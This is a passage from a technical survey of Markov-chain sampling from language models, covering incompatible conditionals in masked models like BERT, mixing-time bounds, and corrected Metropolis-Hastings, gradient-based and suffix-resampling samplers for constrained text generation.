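In Goyal and colleagues' example, we can go from aa to bb by changing either token first. Changing the first token first gives (0.01/0.99) × (0.5/0.5), or 1/99. Changing the second token first gives (0.5/0.5) × (0.99/0.01), or 99. The two results differ by a factor of 9,801, so δ is about −9.2.

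Real models are much less extreme but still fail. Sana and colleagues tested 300 rectangles per model on passages from the web, taking the replacements from each model's 50 most probable tokens. The average size of δ was 0.64 for the smaller BERT, 0.80 for the larger one, and between 0.70 and 0.76 for two versions of RoBERTa and for ModernBERT. A value of 0.7 means the two routes disagree by a factor of about 2. GPT-2 scored exactly 0, which was certain in advance because its ratios come from the probabilities of complete texts, so the intermediate texts always cancel.

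Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, earlier checked the same identity on neighbouring words, using sets of four pairs such as "Brown cats", "Brown dogs", "White cats" and "White dogs". Over 7,431 sets, the average discrepancy was 0.84 for the smaller RoBERTa and 0.79 for the larger, close to the later results.

A masked model's single-token predictions can contradict each other because they contain more free numbers than a joint distribution. Take a text of two tokens, each of which can be one of two letters. A joint distribution has four probabilities that add up to 1, so three of them can vary freely. A left-to-right model also sets three numbers, one for the first token and one for the second token given each possible first token. A masked model sets four, two for each token, and the fourth can contradict the other three. For a text of L tokens,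 a masked model's single-token predictions contain about L times as many free numbers as a joint distribution.

Sana and colleagues call incompatibility a structural consequence of how masked models learn. This claim goes somewhat beyond what they measured. A masked model that predicted every hidden token with exactly the right probabilities would pass the test, because the true conditionals of a language come from one distribution. But training does not require a model's errors to be consistent with each other. Larger models have not done better so far, though the largest in the rectangle test had only 355 million parameters.

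A *dependency network* is a set of separately learned conditional distributions, one for each variable given all the others. Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, interpret masked models this way. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) contrasts masked models, whose dependencies form cycles, with left-to-right models, whose dependencies run in only one direction.

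### The stationary distribution

Even with incompatible conditionals, the chain has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it from any starting text. BERT gives every token a positive probability at every position, including the token the sampler has just masked, so the chain can reach every text of the same length and does not cycle. Sampling only from the 100 most probable tokens, as Wang and Cho did, removes this guarantee because many moves then have probability zero.

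In the two-letter example, half the steps redraw the first letter, after which the two match with probability 0.99, and half redraw the second, after which they match with probability 0.5. The chain therefore converges to a distribution in which the letters match in 74.5 per cent of texts, the average of the two. Given either letter, the other is the same with probability 0.745, which differs from both of the original predictions.

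The result also depends on the order of the updates, as Choi, Gouk and Whitammer note in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026), which applies the same idea to answers from large autoregressive models. If each round redraws the second token and then the first, the letters match 99 per cent of the time at the end of a round, compared with 50 per cent if the order is reversed. The order would make no difference if the conditionals were compatible.

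This matters when measuring a model's biases. Researchers often hide one word and compare the probabilities the model gives two candidates. If the conditionals were compatible, the ratio of those probabilities would equal the ratio of the two complete texts' probabilities in the stationary distribution. Because they are not, a word that is twice as likely as another in a single prediction may be more or less than twice as common in the texts the chain produces.

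Computing the stationary distribution directly requires finding an eigenvector with one entry for every possible text, or roughly 10⁹⁰ entries for 20 tokens. Sana and colleagues tried approximations that ranked texts by how often they occurred, but the numbers did not match. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* takes the remaining option, which is to run the chain and examine the texts it produces. It borrows this method from psychology experiments in which people pass a message from one to the next until it reflects what they expect to hear. The method works only if the chain runs long enough to get close to its stationary distribution.

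### Two bounds on the mixing time

Physicists call this kind of chain *Glauber dynamics*, after Roy Glauber, who introduced it in 1963 to study magnets. Sana and colleagues use this connection to bound the mixing time in terms of the *temperature* τ, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A τ below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier, a τ above 1 makes the token probabilities more equal, and τ = 1 leaves the predictions unchanged.

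The upper bound applies when tokens influence each other weakly. Let cᵢⱼ be the largest possible change in the prediction at position i, in total variation distance, when only the token at position j changes. For each position i, add up cᵢⱼ over all the other positions, and let α be the largest of these sums. If α is below 1, the chain on texts of n tokens comes within ε of its stationary distribution after at most

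n/(1 − α) · (log n + log 1/ε) steps

To see why, consider two copies of the chain that start from different texts. Each step redraws the same position in both and makes the new tokens agree as often as possible. Suppose the copies disagree at each position with probability at most D. After a redraw, they disagree at the redrawn position with probability at most αD, because only existing disagreements can make the model's predictions for the two copies differ. If α is below 1, disagreements disappear faster than they spread. With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 304 steps for 20 tokens and 664 for 40, so doubling the length slightly more than doubles the bound.

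The lower bound covers the opposite case, in which the chain enters a *basin*, a set of texts that it rarely leaves. Suppose that at every position where a change could take the chain out of the basin, the current token has the highest score, and that it beats every token that would lead out by at least Δ. Each such token then has probability at most exp(−Δ/τ). With a vocabulary of |V| tokens, the chain leaves with probability at most |V| exp(−Δ/τ) per step. If the basin holds no more than half of the stationary distribution, the mixing time is at least

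exp(Δ/τ) / (4|V|)

Halving the temperature squares the exponential, so a stable basin quickly becomes very hard to leave as the temperature falls.

Neither bound is very informative about BERT under normal conditions. Sana and colleagues used variations on one 14-token sentence to estimate α at 1.04 for τ = 10 and 0.94 for τ = 11. These estimates can only be too low, so the upper bound applies at best above a temperature of 10, where BERT's output is a string of unrelated words. The lower bound is loose. For the longest-lasting trap they found, it guarantees a mixing time of at least 0.014 steps, but the chain stayed there for 4,950 steps.

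### What the chains did

The experiments are more informative than the bounds. One ran pairs of chains on the smaller RoBERTa, starting each pair from two unrelated passages. Both chains resampled the same positions, with their new tokens matched as often as possible, until the two texts were identical. The typical pair became identical quickly at high temperatures but not within 10,000 steps at low ones. The change occurred at a temperature of about 1.5 to 2, and somewhat higher for longer texts. A pair that stays different does not prove that the chain mixes slowly, since another way of pairing the tokens might have worked sooner.

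The traps are more direct evidence. Sana and colleagues ran 30 chains on BERT for 10,000 steps each at τ = 1 and found 17 episodes in which the meaning barely changed, lasting from 150 to 4,950 steps and averaging 671. The longest involved a row of 15 full stops, each of which BERT predicted from the others with probability of at least 0.997. The sentence "it has been used as the theme song for jesus christ superstar" lasted 650 steps, and one chain spent more than 3,000 steps on variations of a sentence about population density. In 13 of the 17 episodes, at least one token was not BERT's first choice, so the conditions of the lower bound did not hold, but the rest of the sentence still kept the text from changing much.

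A stable text can still be false. For example, another chain stayed for its last 8,000 steps on a claim that people in 20th-century England made ornamental guacamole by filling wooden jars with vegetables.

Some results look more favourable. At a temperature of 1.4, the number of steps that BERT's chain needed to move a set distance in meaning from its starting text grew like n log n, as in the upper bound. But moving away from the start is only part of mixing, because a chain can do that and then spend half its run on full stops. Of 50 chains that started with subjects such as food or sport, 46 scored above an even-split baseline for political content at some point. This is weak evidence of mixing between topics, because the researchers checked each chain every 200 steps and it had to exceed the baseline only once. At the end, the average exceeded the baseline only for the chains that had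 started with food. Whether politics is common in the stationary distribution remains unclear.

The main difficulty for a user is finding a value of τ that gives readable text and also lets the chain move freely. Around τ = 1 the text is often readable but the chain can get stuck for thousands of steps, while above τ = 2 the chain moves freely but produces nonsense. If a chain spends its whole run in one basin, a safety guarantee about the stationary distribution would not cover the text it produces.

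### Choosing the target first

Goyal and colleagues instead choose a target distribution first, then build a chain that converges to it. They define the target using one of two energies. The raw energy is minus the sum of BERT's raw scores for each token when its position is hidden, which gives the distribution P that Wang and Cho wrote down. The normalised energy converts the scores at each position into probabilities, then sums the negative log probabilities of the sequence's tokens.

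BERT's prediction for a hidden token now serves only as a proposal. If the current text x has the token v at the hidden position and the new text y has the token w there, the Metropolis-Hastings ratio is

r = exp(E(x) − E(y)) · q(v) / q(w)

where q is BERT's prediction for that position. Because every proposal has a positive probability, the chain converges to the chosen target whether or not BERT's conditionals are compatible. With an explicit energy, a user can also add the energy of a constraint, which the uncorrected chain has no place for.

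The target distribution still has to be chosen. In the two-letter example, the normalised energy gives aa and bb a weight of 0.99 × 0.5 each and the other two texts 0.01 × 0.5 each. The letters therefore match 99 per cent of the time, compared with 74.5 per cent for the uncorrected chain. Torroba Hennigen and Kim show that this kind of energy can distort even compatible conditionals. For example, if the letters really match 90 per cent of the time and the model predicts this correctly in both directions, matching texts get a weight of 0.9² and the others 0.1², so the letters match 98.8 per cent of the time under the target.

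They also measured the effect on pairs of hidden words, where they could compute everything exactly. They used perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty, so lower is better. For neighbouring words in one set of sentences, the smaller BERT had a perplexity of 75 when it predicted the two words independently. Perplexity rose to 126 with the normalised energy and to 13,568 with the raw energy. It was 22 with a third distribution, chosen so that its conditionals were as close as possible to BERT's. A better target therefore exists, but computing it took more than 28,000 runs of the network for each two-word example and is intractable for whole sentences.

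The correction nevertheless improved the text. Goyal and colleagues compared the chains on German-to-English translation with a masked translation model, using BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale up to 100. The uncorrected chain scored 9.0 and kept getting worse as it ran, while the chain with the normalised energy scored 24.7. For free text from the smaller BERT, three readers rated coherence at 1.23 out of 4 without the correction, 1.6 with the normalised energy and 2.05 with the raw energy. The normalised energy gave lower perplexity on word pairs, however, so neither energy is clearly better.

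Wang and Cho got their more fluent samples by excluding improbable tokens. Goyal and colleagues found that similar restrictions improved the uncorrected chain's text mainly because they made the chain explore less.

Correcting the target did not make the chain fast. To compute the energy of a proposed text, the sampler must hide each position in turn, so a step on a text of 20 tokens takes about 20 runs of the network instead of one. Only 8 to 13 per cent of steps led to a new text, which Goyal and colleagues take as a sign of slow mixing, though they give no bound on the mixing time. Proposing several tokens at once raised this rate to about 40 per cent in translation and 20 per cent for free text. Goyal and colleagues also found that rows of full stops have very low energy in both versions. Since the target favours these texts, even a perfect sampler would keep producing them.

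### Text diffusion models

Diffusion language models also fill in hidden tokens, and they are now much larger than BERT. *From Interface to Inference* (2026) reports that researchers have scaled them from 7 to 100 billion parameters. It traces their ability to fill positions in any order back to masked models and to Wang and Cho.

If the sampler keeps each token once it has revealed it, generation ends after at most n steps, so mixing time is irrelevant. Each fixed order of revealing the tokens also defines a proper joint distribution, even if the model's single-token predictions are incompatible, because multiplying the probability of each token given those already visible gives the probability of the text. *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (2026) makes this point about masked models in general. However, nothing in the model determines which order to use.

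Suppose a model with the two-letter predictions gives a and b equal probability when both positions are hidden. It produces matching letters 99 per cent of the time if the second token is revealed first, but 50 per cent of the time if the first token is. *DUEL* (2026) states the general result that one trained network yields a different distribution for each rule about which positions to reveal next. A user who wants to condition a diffusion model on a constraint therefore has to fix this rule as part of the prior.

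Revealing several tokens at once, each drawn independently, adds a separate error. *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) describes this as a more fundamental limitation than inaccurate predictions. Drawing tokens independently also limits a standard remedy for slow chains, redrawing a large block of tokens together. *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling* (2024) shows that larger blocks speed up mixing if the sampler draws their tokens jointly. A network that predicts all positions in parallel can't draw them jointly, and drawing them independently can take much longer to reach the most probable texts.

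Sana and colleagues suggest that diffusion models may have the same basins as masked models, but they did not test any. Their results would apply most directly to a sampler that masks finished tokens again and redraws them, because it would also be a Markov chain on complete texts. Running a few dozen long chains on such a sampler, as they did with BERT, would show whether a model with billions of parameters also gets stuck on rows of full stops.

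## How do samplers edit a draft towards a wanted attribute?

A Metropolis-Hastings sampler can use any constraint that scores complete texts, but it needs proposals that have a good chance of being accepted. Samplers for sentiment, style and keywords differ mainly in how they choose their edits, and several of the fastest are not guaranteed to converge.

### Changing one word at a time

Su, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Discriminator in Sentence Generation*, used Gibbs sampling to write short reviews with a chosen sentiment. The constraint is a classifier's probability that the sentence has that sentiment. Scoring the whole vocabulary at every step would be too slow, so a separate network picks the five most likely candidates for the word being replaced, and the sampler chooses among them. In one example, the sampler changes "When this film came out" to "Worst movie ever made!"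 one word at a time.

The shortlist removes the guarantee of convergence, as does Wang and Cho's restriction to the 100 most probable tokens. After 100 passes over the sentence, the program returns the most probable sentence it has found that the classifier rates above 0.6, so the output isn't a random draw. The user also has to fix the number of words in advance, which was eight in the main experiments.

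*CGMH* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) lets the sentence change length. Each step picks a word at random and proposes, with equal probability, to replace it, delete it or insert a new word next to it.

- Replacement redraws the word given all the others, as in Gibbs sampling.
- Insertion opens a gap at that point and draws a word for it in the same way.
- Deletion removes the word.

The sampler always accepts a replacement, because it is a Gibbs step. For an insertion, the probability of proposing a particular word is the probability of the resulting sentence divided by the total for all the ways of filling the gap. The new sentence then cancels out of the Metropolis-Hastings ratio:

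r = (total probability of all the sentences that filling the gap can produce) / (probability of the current sentence)

Suppose the current sentence has probability 10⁻¹², and the sentences made by inserting one word into a given gap have a total probability of 3 × 10⁻¹³. The sampler accepts the insertion with probability 0.3, whichever word it drew. The deletion that undoes it has the inverse ratio, about 3.3, which is above 1, so the sampler always accepts the deletion. In a paraphrasing experiment, the sampler accepted 8 to 11 per cent of insertions and 3 to 5 per cent of deletions.

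A required keyword is a hard constraint. The chain starts from the bare list of keywords, and any edit that removes one has r = 0. The sampler turned "decision", "build" and "home" into "The decision is to build a new home." Volunteers rated the fluency of its sentences at 0.45 to 0.65 out of 1, depending on the number of keywords. Sentences from a search method that fits the keywords in from left to right were rated 0.32 to 0.55.

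The sampler took about 150 steps to turn keywords into a fluent sentence. For paraphrases, the chain started from the original sentence. When Miao and colleagues started it from random words instead, the results were still poor at the end of the run. The chain had not mixed, because its output still depended heavily on where it started. To save time, the sampler also considers only a shortlist of words for each gap, so it can replace a word outside the shortlist but can't put it back, which violates detailed balance.

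Most random edits are useless. If a sentence lacks a word before "very", editing it elsewhere will not help much. *Show Me How To Revise* (He and Li, 2021) trained a classifier on deliberately damaged sentences to predict where an edit is needed and whether to insert or replace a word. When one keyword was required, 50 guided steps gave slightly more fluent sentences than 200 random ones, as measured by GPT-2's probabilities. He and Li left the probabilities of choosing the position and type of edit out of the acceptance ratio because the results were better without them. The chain therefore no longer samples correctly from its target, but this mattered little because the goal was to find one fluent sentence.

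### Mix and Match

Mireshghallah and colleagues took the corrected BERT sampler of Goyal and colleagues and added constraints to its energy. To revise a source text x₀, their sampler, Mix and Match, uses

E(x) = E_BERT(x) + α · E_attribute(x) + β · E_changes(x, x₀) + γ · E_meaning(x, x₀)

E_BERT, the raw energy from the earlier sampler, replaces the prior. E_attribute is minus the logarithm of a classifier's probability that x has the wanted attribute. E_changes counts the tokens that differ from the source, and E_meaning penalises differences in meaning from the source, as measured by another network. To continue a prompt instead of revising a text, the sampler drops the last two terms, fills the rest of the text with hidden tokens and leaves the prompt unchanged. The sampler needs only the output of each scoring program, so it can use programs whose workings the user can't inspect.

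The proposal is again BERT's prediction q for a hidden token, and the acceptance ratio is

r = exp(E(x) − E(y)) · q(old token) / q(new token)

Suppose the source is "the service was terrible" and the goal is a positive sentence. With the last word hidden, BERT gives "terrible" a probability of 0.04 and "excellent" 0.08, and the sampler draws "excellent". With α = β = 1 and no meaning term, the energies might be as follows.

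| Sentence | BERT | Attribute | Changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the service was terrible" | 10.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 13.00 |
| "the service was excellent" | 10.50 | 0.05 | 1 | 11.55 |

BERT's energy is slightly worse for the new sentence, but the classifier's is much better. The ratio is exp(1.45) × 0.04/0.08, or about 2.1, so the sampler accepts the change. If we raise β to 3, the new sentence's total energy rises to 13.55, the ratio falls to about 0.29, and the sampler usually keeps "terrible". The weights set the balance between improving sentiment and changing few words.

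The experiments show the same trade-off. On Yelp reviews, a higher weight on limiting changes reversed the sentiment in 83 per cent of cases, as judged by an outside classifier, and altered 1.8 tokens on average. A higher weight on sentiment raised these figures to 90 per cent and 2.8 tokens. Two earlier systems, which had to be trained for the task, reached about 80 per cent and altered around four tokens. An edit can be as small as changing service "among the worst" to "among the finest". Formality was harder because it often requires restructuring the sentence. An outside classifier accepted only 19 to 23 per cent of the attempts to make informal sentences formal, but it was unreliable, since it accepted just 9 per cent of the formal versions written by people.

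When Mix and Match continued a prompt, the classifier inside its energy found the wanted sentiment in 94 to 96 per cent of the texts, but an outside classifier found it in only 65 to 69 per cent. Evaluating the sampler with its own classifier overstates its success, because some of its texts fit that classifier's errors rather than the wanted sentiment. PPLM, which uses gradients from a classifier to adjust GPT-2's internal states as it writes, scored lower with the outside classifier, at 58 to 61 per cent. Human judges preferred the fluency of Mix and Match for texts of 12 and 20 tokens, but narrowly preferred PPLM's at 50.

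Mix and Match took 8 seconds to write 20 tokens, while FUDGE took 0.4. It is proven to converge, like the sampler it builds on, but each chain made only 8 to 15 passes over the text, and nobody has shown that this is enough to get close to the target distribution.

### Why single-token edits get stuck

*A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the main problem with changing one word at a time. Its example is the sentence "How are you?" with a target that favours Shakespearean English. "How art thou?" would have low energy, but it differs in two words. Changing either word first gives "How art you?" or "How are thou?", and both are ungrammatical.

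The acceptance step cannot solve this. When the sampler redraws a position, it makes a particular change with probability q(new) · min(1, r), which equals the smaller of

q(new) and exp(E(x) − E(y)) · q(old)

The first quantity is small if BERT rarely proposes the word, and the second is small if the halfway sentence has high energy. BERT probably rarely proposes "art", because it learned from modern English. If it gives "art" a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chain needs at least 10,000 redraws of that position on average to make the first change, even if the result has a much higher probability under the target. The chain would then probably change "art" back before it reached "thou".

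Requirements that interact cause the same problem. *Language Generation via Combinatorial Constraint Satisfaction* (2020) reports that CGMH, which proposes one-word changes, is easily trapped in a sentence that violates the constraints, because it rejects nearly every neighbouring sentence.

### Rewriting the whole sentence

Forristal and colleagues used a large language model to propose complete rewrites. At each step, they prompted Flan-T5-XXL, an instruction-following model from Google, with the current sentence, one worked example and a request such as "Rewrite this sentence in the style of William Shakespeare." The model can change several words at once and make the sentence longer or shorter.

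The proposal probability q(y | x) is the probability Flan-T5-XXL assigns to y when prompted with x. To compute q(x | y), the program puts y in the prompt and scores x as the output. The model often returned the sentence unchanged, which slowed the chain. To make real edits easier to accept, Forristal and colleagues replaced q(x | y) in the acceptance ratio with q(x | x), the probability of copying the current sentence.

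This change can be very large. Suppose the model copies "How are you?" with probability 0.5, but produces "How are you?" only once in a million tries when prompted to make "How art thou?" more Shakespearean. The altered ratio is then 500,000 times the correct one. As the paper acknowledges, the sampler no longer has the usual guarantee. The energy for these tasks also has no language-model term, only terms for style and similarity to the source, so the text's fluency comes from Flan-T5-XXL's proposed rewrites. In practice, the method is a search guided by the energy, which runs ten chains and returns the sentence with the lowest energy.

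One experiment compared the samples with a known distribution, that of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, when asked to paraphrase a line of 13 tokens. Ten whole-sentence steps per sample gave an average energy closer to that of exact samples than 130 single-token steps did. But samples can have the right average energy without having the right distribution, and the step counts exclude the computation used to run Flan-T5-XXL.

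The main score for style transfer is the outputs' average similarity to a human-written version, with a zero for any output that is not fluent or not in the wanted style. A simpler baseline was to prompt Flan-T5-XXL for several rewrites of the source and pick the one with the lowest energy.

| Direction | Mix and Match | Best of several rewrites | Block Metropolis-Hastings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern to Shakespearean | 0.051 | 0.245 | 0.286 |
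| Shakespearean to modern | 0.151 | 0.329 | 0.320 |
| Informal to formal | 0.032 | 0.408 | 0.504 |
| Formal to informal | 0.266 | 0.385 | 0.382 |

Most of the improvement over Mix and Match seems to come from the larger model, since a baseline that just picks the best rewrite achieves much of the same improvement. For Shakespeare, the chains also had about 200 rewrites per sentence, while the baseline had only 10. The result for formal English is the best evidence for revising step by step, because both methods had about 100 rewrites. In all four directions, however, the classifier that judged the style was also the one used in the energy.

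### Following the gradient

Another way to change many tokens at once is to calculate which changes would lower the energy. A language model first converts each token into an *embedding*, a vector of numbers, and it can also process vectors that correspond to no token. The gradient of the energy shows how to shift the vector at each position to change the energy fastest. *Langevin dynamics* takes a small step downhill and adds random noise z:

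e′ = e − η∇E(e) + √(2η) · z

For continuous variables and very small steps η, the points this process visits follow the distribution proportional to exp(−E). Text is discrete, so the result must be converted back into tokens.

*COLD Decoding* (2022) runs Langevin dynamics on scores for every vocabulary token at each position. It converts the scores into text only at the end, choosing among the tokens that the language model ranks highest.

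*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduces MuCoLa, a sampler that works with embeddings, which take much less memory than scores for the whole vocabulary. After every step, MuCoLa moves each vector to the nearest embedding of a real token. Without this correction, most of the low-energy results were garbled.

MuCoLa also replaces fixed weights with thresholds. A user might require a classifier's probability of positive sentiment to exceed a certain value. The weight on that constraint rises while the text is below the threshold and drops towards zero once the text passes, leaving only the language model's energy. The goal is therefore a hard-constraint posterior.

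When the task was to write positive continuations of 20 tokens, MuCoLa used two sentiment classifiers as constraints, and a third classified 96 per cent of its outputs as positive, compared with 61 per cent for GPT2-Large without constraints. DExperts, a left-to-right method that uses two extra language models, reached 95 per cent, but its text had a perplexity of 55, compared with 29 for MuCoLa. On a task that required four or five given words in one text, MuCoLa included all of them 99.7 per cent of the time and COLD 94.5 per cent. Human raters found MuCoLa's sentences more fluent than COLD's, but they preferred those of a left-to-right search method, which included all the words in 91 per cent of its texts.

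MuCoLa is 15 to 20 times slower than ordinary generation, and the user has to set the text's length in advance. Texts of 50 tokens often ended in repetition, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to the high probability that language models assign to repetitive text. The noise also shrinks during the run, which probably makes the repetition worse because the chain can settle on highly likely text. When asked for a positive text containing a typically negative word, or the reverse, the sampler failed about 90 per cent of the time.

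### Correcting the gradient samplers

Du, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, showed that neither COLD nor MuCoLa converges to its stated target. COLD samples from a distribution over continuous vectors. Its formula looks the same as the one for text, but nearly all those vectors lie between real tokens and can have very different energies.

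MuCoLa computes gradients only at real tokens. These gradients don't determine the tokens' relative probabilities, just as we can't tell which of two places is higher from the slope of the ground at each. Two energy functions can have identical gradients at every token and still give the tokens very different probabilities. MuCoLa would behave identically for both, so it must sample from the wrong distribution for at least one of them.

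To measure the error, Du and colleagues used a small artificial language with two tokens, for which they could compute the exact distribution. COLD was far from the target. MuCoLa came fairly close with some step sizes but never reached it. With GPT-2, they compared the energies along each chain with those of 2,000 exact samples and found that MuCoLa's energies settled at the wrong level.

Adding an acceptance step to MuCoLa doesn't work, because the probability of ending up at a particular token is an integral over all the vectors closest to it, in too many dimensions to compute. Their first corrected sampler, p-NCG, therefore uses the gradient to give every token in the vocabulary a proposal probability directly:

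q(y | x) ∝ exp(−½ ∇E(x) · (y − x) − ‖y − x‖ₚᵖ / 2α)

Here x and y are the embeddings of the current and proposed texts. The first term favours tokens that would lower the energy if it changed linearly. This approximation fails over long distances, so the second term makes distant tokens less likely, more strongly when the step size α is small. The formula splits into a separate factor for each position, so the sampler can draw all the new tokens in parallel. It then computes the gradient at the proposed text to find q(x | y) and applies the exact Metropolis-Hastings ratio.

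The second sampler, Gibbs with Langevin, proposes a change at only one position and never proposes the current token. This is more efficient late in a run. By that stage, p-NCG changed at most one token at a time, and about 15 per cent of its proposals changed nothing. A hybrid starts with p-NCG and then switches to Gibbs with Langevin.

Du and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of targets whose energy is a quadratic function of the embeddings, the mixing time without the acceptance step grows at least exponentially in 1/α as α shrinks. For these targets, it is therefore impractical to skip the acceptance step and make α small enough for the error to disappear.

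The samplers were tested on short restaurant reviews that had to be about one of seven types of food. The language model was a version of GPT-2 trained on such reviews.

| Method | Correct food type | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no constraint | 12% | 5.1 |
| FUDGE | 30% | 5.6 |
| p-NCG | 96% | 6.8 |
| p-NCG, then Gibbs with Langevin | 99% | 5.2 |

MuCoLa's text had a perplexity of 33. The hybrid sampler was about as fluent as the unconstrained model and almost always stayed on topic, though it repeated single words more often. These differences are large, but the test had only 140 sentences of 20 tokens per method, all in one narrow domain. As the paper notes, a correct sampler need not produce better text than an incorrect one, because the incorrect sampler's shortcuts may happen to help. The corrected samplers have the same kind of guarantee as Mix and Match, with no useful bound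 on how long they would take to mix on a real language model.

### Redrawing the response and its biases

Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, use gradients and still let the language model write from left to right. Alongside the response Y, their method keeps a second sequence B of *bias tokens*, one for each position. The bias tokens need not form a readable sentence, since their job is to pull the response towards the constraint. The target is a joint distribution,

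P(Y, B) ∝ p(Y | B) · exp(f(B))

where f scores how well a sequence meets the constraint and p(Y | B) is the language model's distribution after the biases have changed its scores. The method starts with an ordinary response and repeats two steps.

1. Copy Y into B. Compute the gradient of f and use it to draw a new bias token at every position, favouring tokens that should raise f.
2. Write a new response from left to right. At each position, lower the model's score for every token according to how far its embedding is from that of the bias token, then take the token with the highest score.

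This would be Gibbs sampling with two large blocks if both steps drew from the exact conditional distributions, but neither does. The exact distribution for B includes p(Y | B), which would take too long to compute for every possible B, so the method only approximates it by starting from Y. The second step always takes the top token instead of sampling one. Finally, the program returns the response that best meets the constraint, not the last one. The method therefore has no proof of convergence. Even an exact sampler for this target would not draw from the usual posterior p(x)φ(x)/Z, because f scores the bias tokens and not the response.

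In exchange, the method is fast. It produced 23 tokens per second, compared with 9.5 for BOLT, an earlier method that uses continuous bias vectors and must compute gradients through the generation of the whole response. On positive continuations, two outside classifiers gave average probabilities of 0.89 and 0.98, compared with 0.75 and 0.88 for BOLT and 0.84 and 0.90 for MuCoLa. The perplexity was 12, slightly higher than BOLT's 10 but much lower than MuCoLa's 35.

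When keywords were required, the new method succeeded 99 per cent of the time, and COLD and MuCoLa succeeded every time. But COLD and MuCoLa had perplexities of 242 and 475, compared with 23 for the new method, so they seem to have forced the words into broken sentences. Kumar and colleagues had reported a perplexity of 23.5 for MuCoLa on a different keyword task, so these comparisons depend heavily on the task and settings. Pynadath and Zhang did not test several constraints at once.

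## How does a Markov chain work with left-to-right models?

An autoregressive model can't easily redraw a word in the middle of a text, because it predicts each token only from the tokens before it. But it can continue any beginning, so *suffix resampling* generates each proposal by keeping the beginning of the current text, deleting the rest and having the model write a new ending.

Suppose the target is p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where r(y) is a score for the text y, such as a rating from a reward model, and β is a positive number. The constraint is therefore φ(y) = exp(r(y)/β), and a smaller β gives the score more influence. Let |y| be the number of tokens in y, including the one that ends the text. Each step runs as follows.

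1. Pick one of the |y| positions at random, each with probability 1/|y|.
2. Keep the tokens before that position and let the model write from there until it ends the text. Call the result y′.
3. Move to y′ with the Metropolis-Hastings probability, and otherwise stay at y.

To find that probability, let s be the beginning that both texts share, and let e and e′ be the old and new endings. The two parts of the ratio are

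π(y′)/π(y) = p(s) p(e′ | s) exp(r(y′)/β) / [p(s) p(e | s) exp(r(y)/β)]

q(y | y′)/q(y′ | y) = [p(e | s)/|y′|] / [p(e′ | s)/|y|]

When we multiply them, all the model's probabilities cancel, and the sampler accepts with probability

min(1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) · |y|/|y′|)

*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) gives the corresponding formula for a different target, the model's own distribution raised to a power. The formula works with any method of choosing the cut and any model that writes the endings.

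Suppose β is 0.5 and a new ending lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.5 and lengthens the text from 80 to 100 tokens. The acceptance probability is exp(−1) × 80/100, or about 0.29. The reverse move has a ratio of about 3.4, so the sampler always accepts it.

The length factor is needed because a particular cut has probability 1/80 in the shorter text but only 1/100 in the longer one, which makes the reverse move less likely. Without this factor, the chain would favour texts in proportion to their length, so a 100-token text would be 25 per cent too common relative to an 80-token one.

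Because the prior cancels, the sampler needs only a model that can continue a text and a program that can score the result, not the model's token probabilities. The prior p(y) is also a proper joint distribution, which avoids the problem of masked models' incompatible predictions. One step can change many words and the length of the text, which Gibbs sampling from BERT cannot do. But changing an early word means discarding everything after it. The chain also slows down once it finds a text that scores much higher than the model's usual output, because most new endings score much lower and are usually rejected. QAlign, which samples answers that a reward model favours, and a method for finding rare harmful outputs both rely on this kind of step.

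### Keeping every draft valid

With a hard constraint, the acceptance ratio is zero whenever the new text is invalid. The model rarely writes a valid SQLite file, so nearly every proposal that starts from the beginning is rejected. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues avoid this by writing the new endings with masked decoding, so every proposal obeys the grammar. The acceptance step then corrects the bias that masking introduces.

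As before, let L be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at one step. Masking produces an ending with the model's probability for it, divided by the product of the L values along the way. The model's own probabilities cancel again, and with a uniform cut the ratio becomes

r = (product of L along the new ending / product of L along the old ending) · |y|/|y′|

For texts of equal length, only the two products remain. The sampler favours endings along which the grammar rarely had to overrule the model.

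In the earlier example with 0 and 1, masking starts 90 per cent of texts with 0, although the correct share is 47 per cent. The product of L is 0.1 for a text that starts with 0 and 1 for a text that starts with 1. Suppose each proposal is a new masked text. A move from 0 to 1 has r = 10, so the chain always accepts it. A move from 1 to 0 has r = 0.1, so the chain accepts it with probability 0.1. In each step, a chain at 0 therefore switches with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a chain at 1 switches with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Switches in the two directions balance when the share of texts starting with 0 is 0.09/(0.1 + 0.09), which is the correct 47 per cent.

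The chain corrects the bias gradually. If it begins with a masked sample, its text starts with 0 in 82 per cent of cases after one step and in about 53 per cent after ten. Rejection sampling would take less computation here. The chain becomes worthwhile when valid texts are rare, as with the SQLite files.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tried three rules for choosing the cut. *Uniform* gives every position the same chance. *Priority* cuts more often where the model is uncertain about the next token, as measured by perplexity. *Restart* always discards the whole text. With Priority, the chance of picking a given cut depends on the text, so the ratio must also include the chance of picking that cut under the new text divided by the chance under the old one.

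The chain provably converges if, from every valid text, it has some chance of restarting from the beginning, because masked decoding can then reach any other valid text in a single step. The distance from the posterior also never increases between steps, but this is true of any chain with the right stationary distribution and does not show how fast the chain converges. In the experiments, the program also excluded the least probable tokens at each step, so strictly speaking the chains could not reach every valid text.

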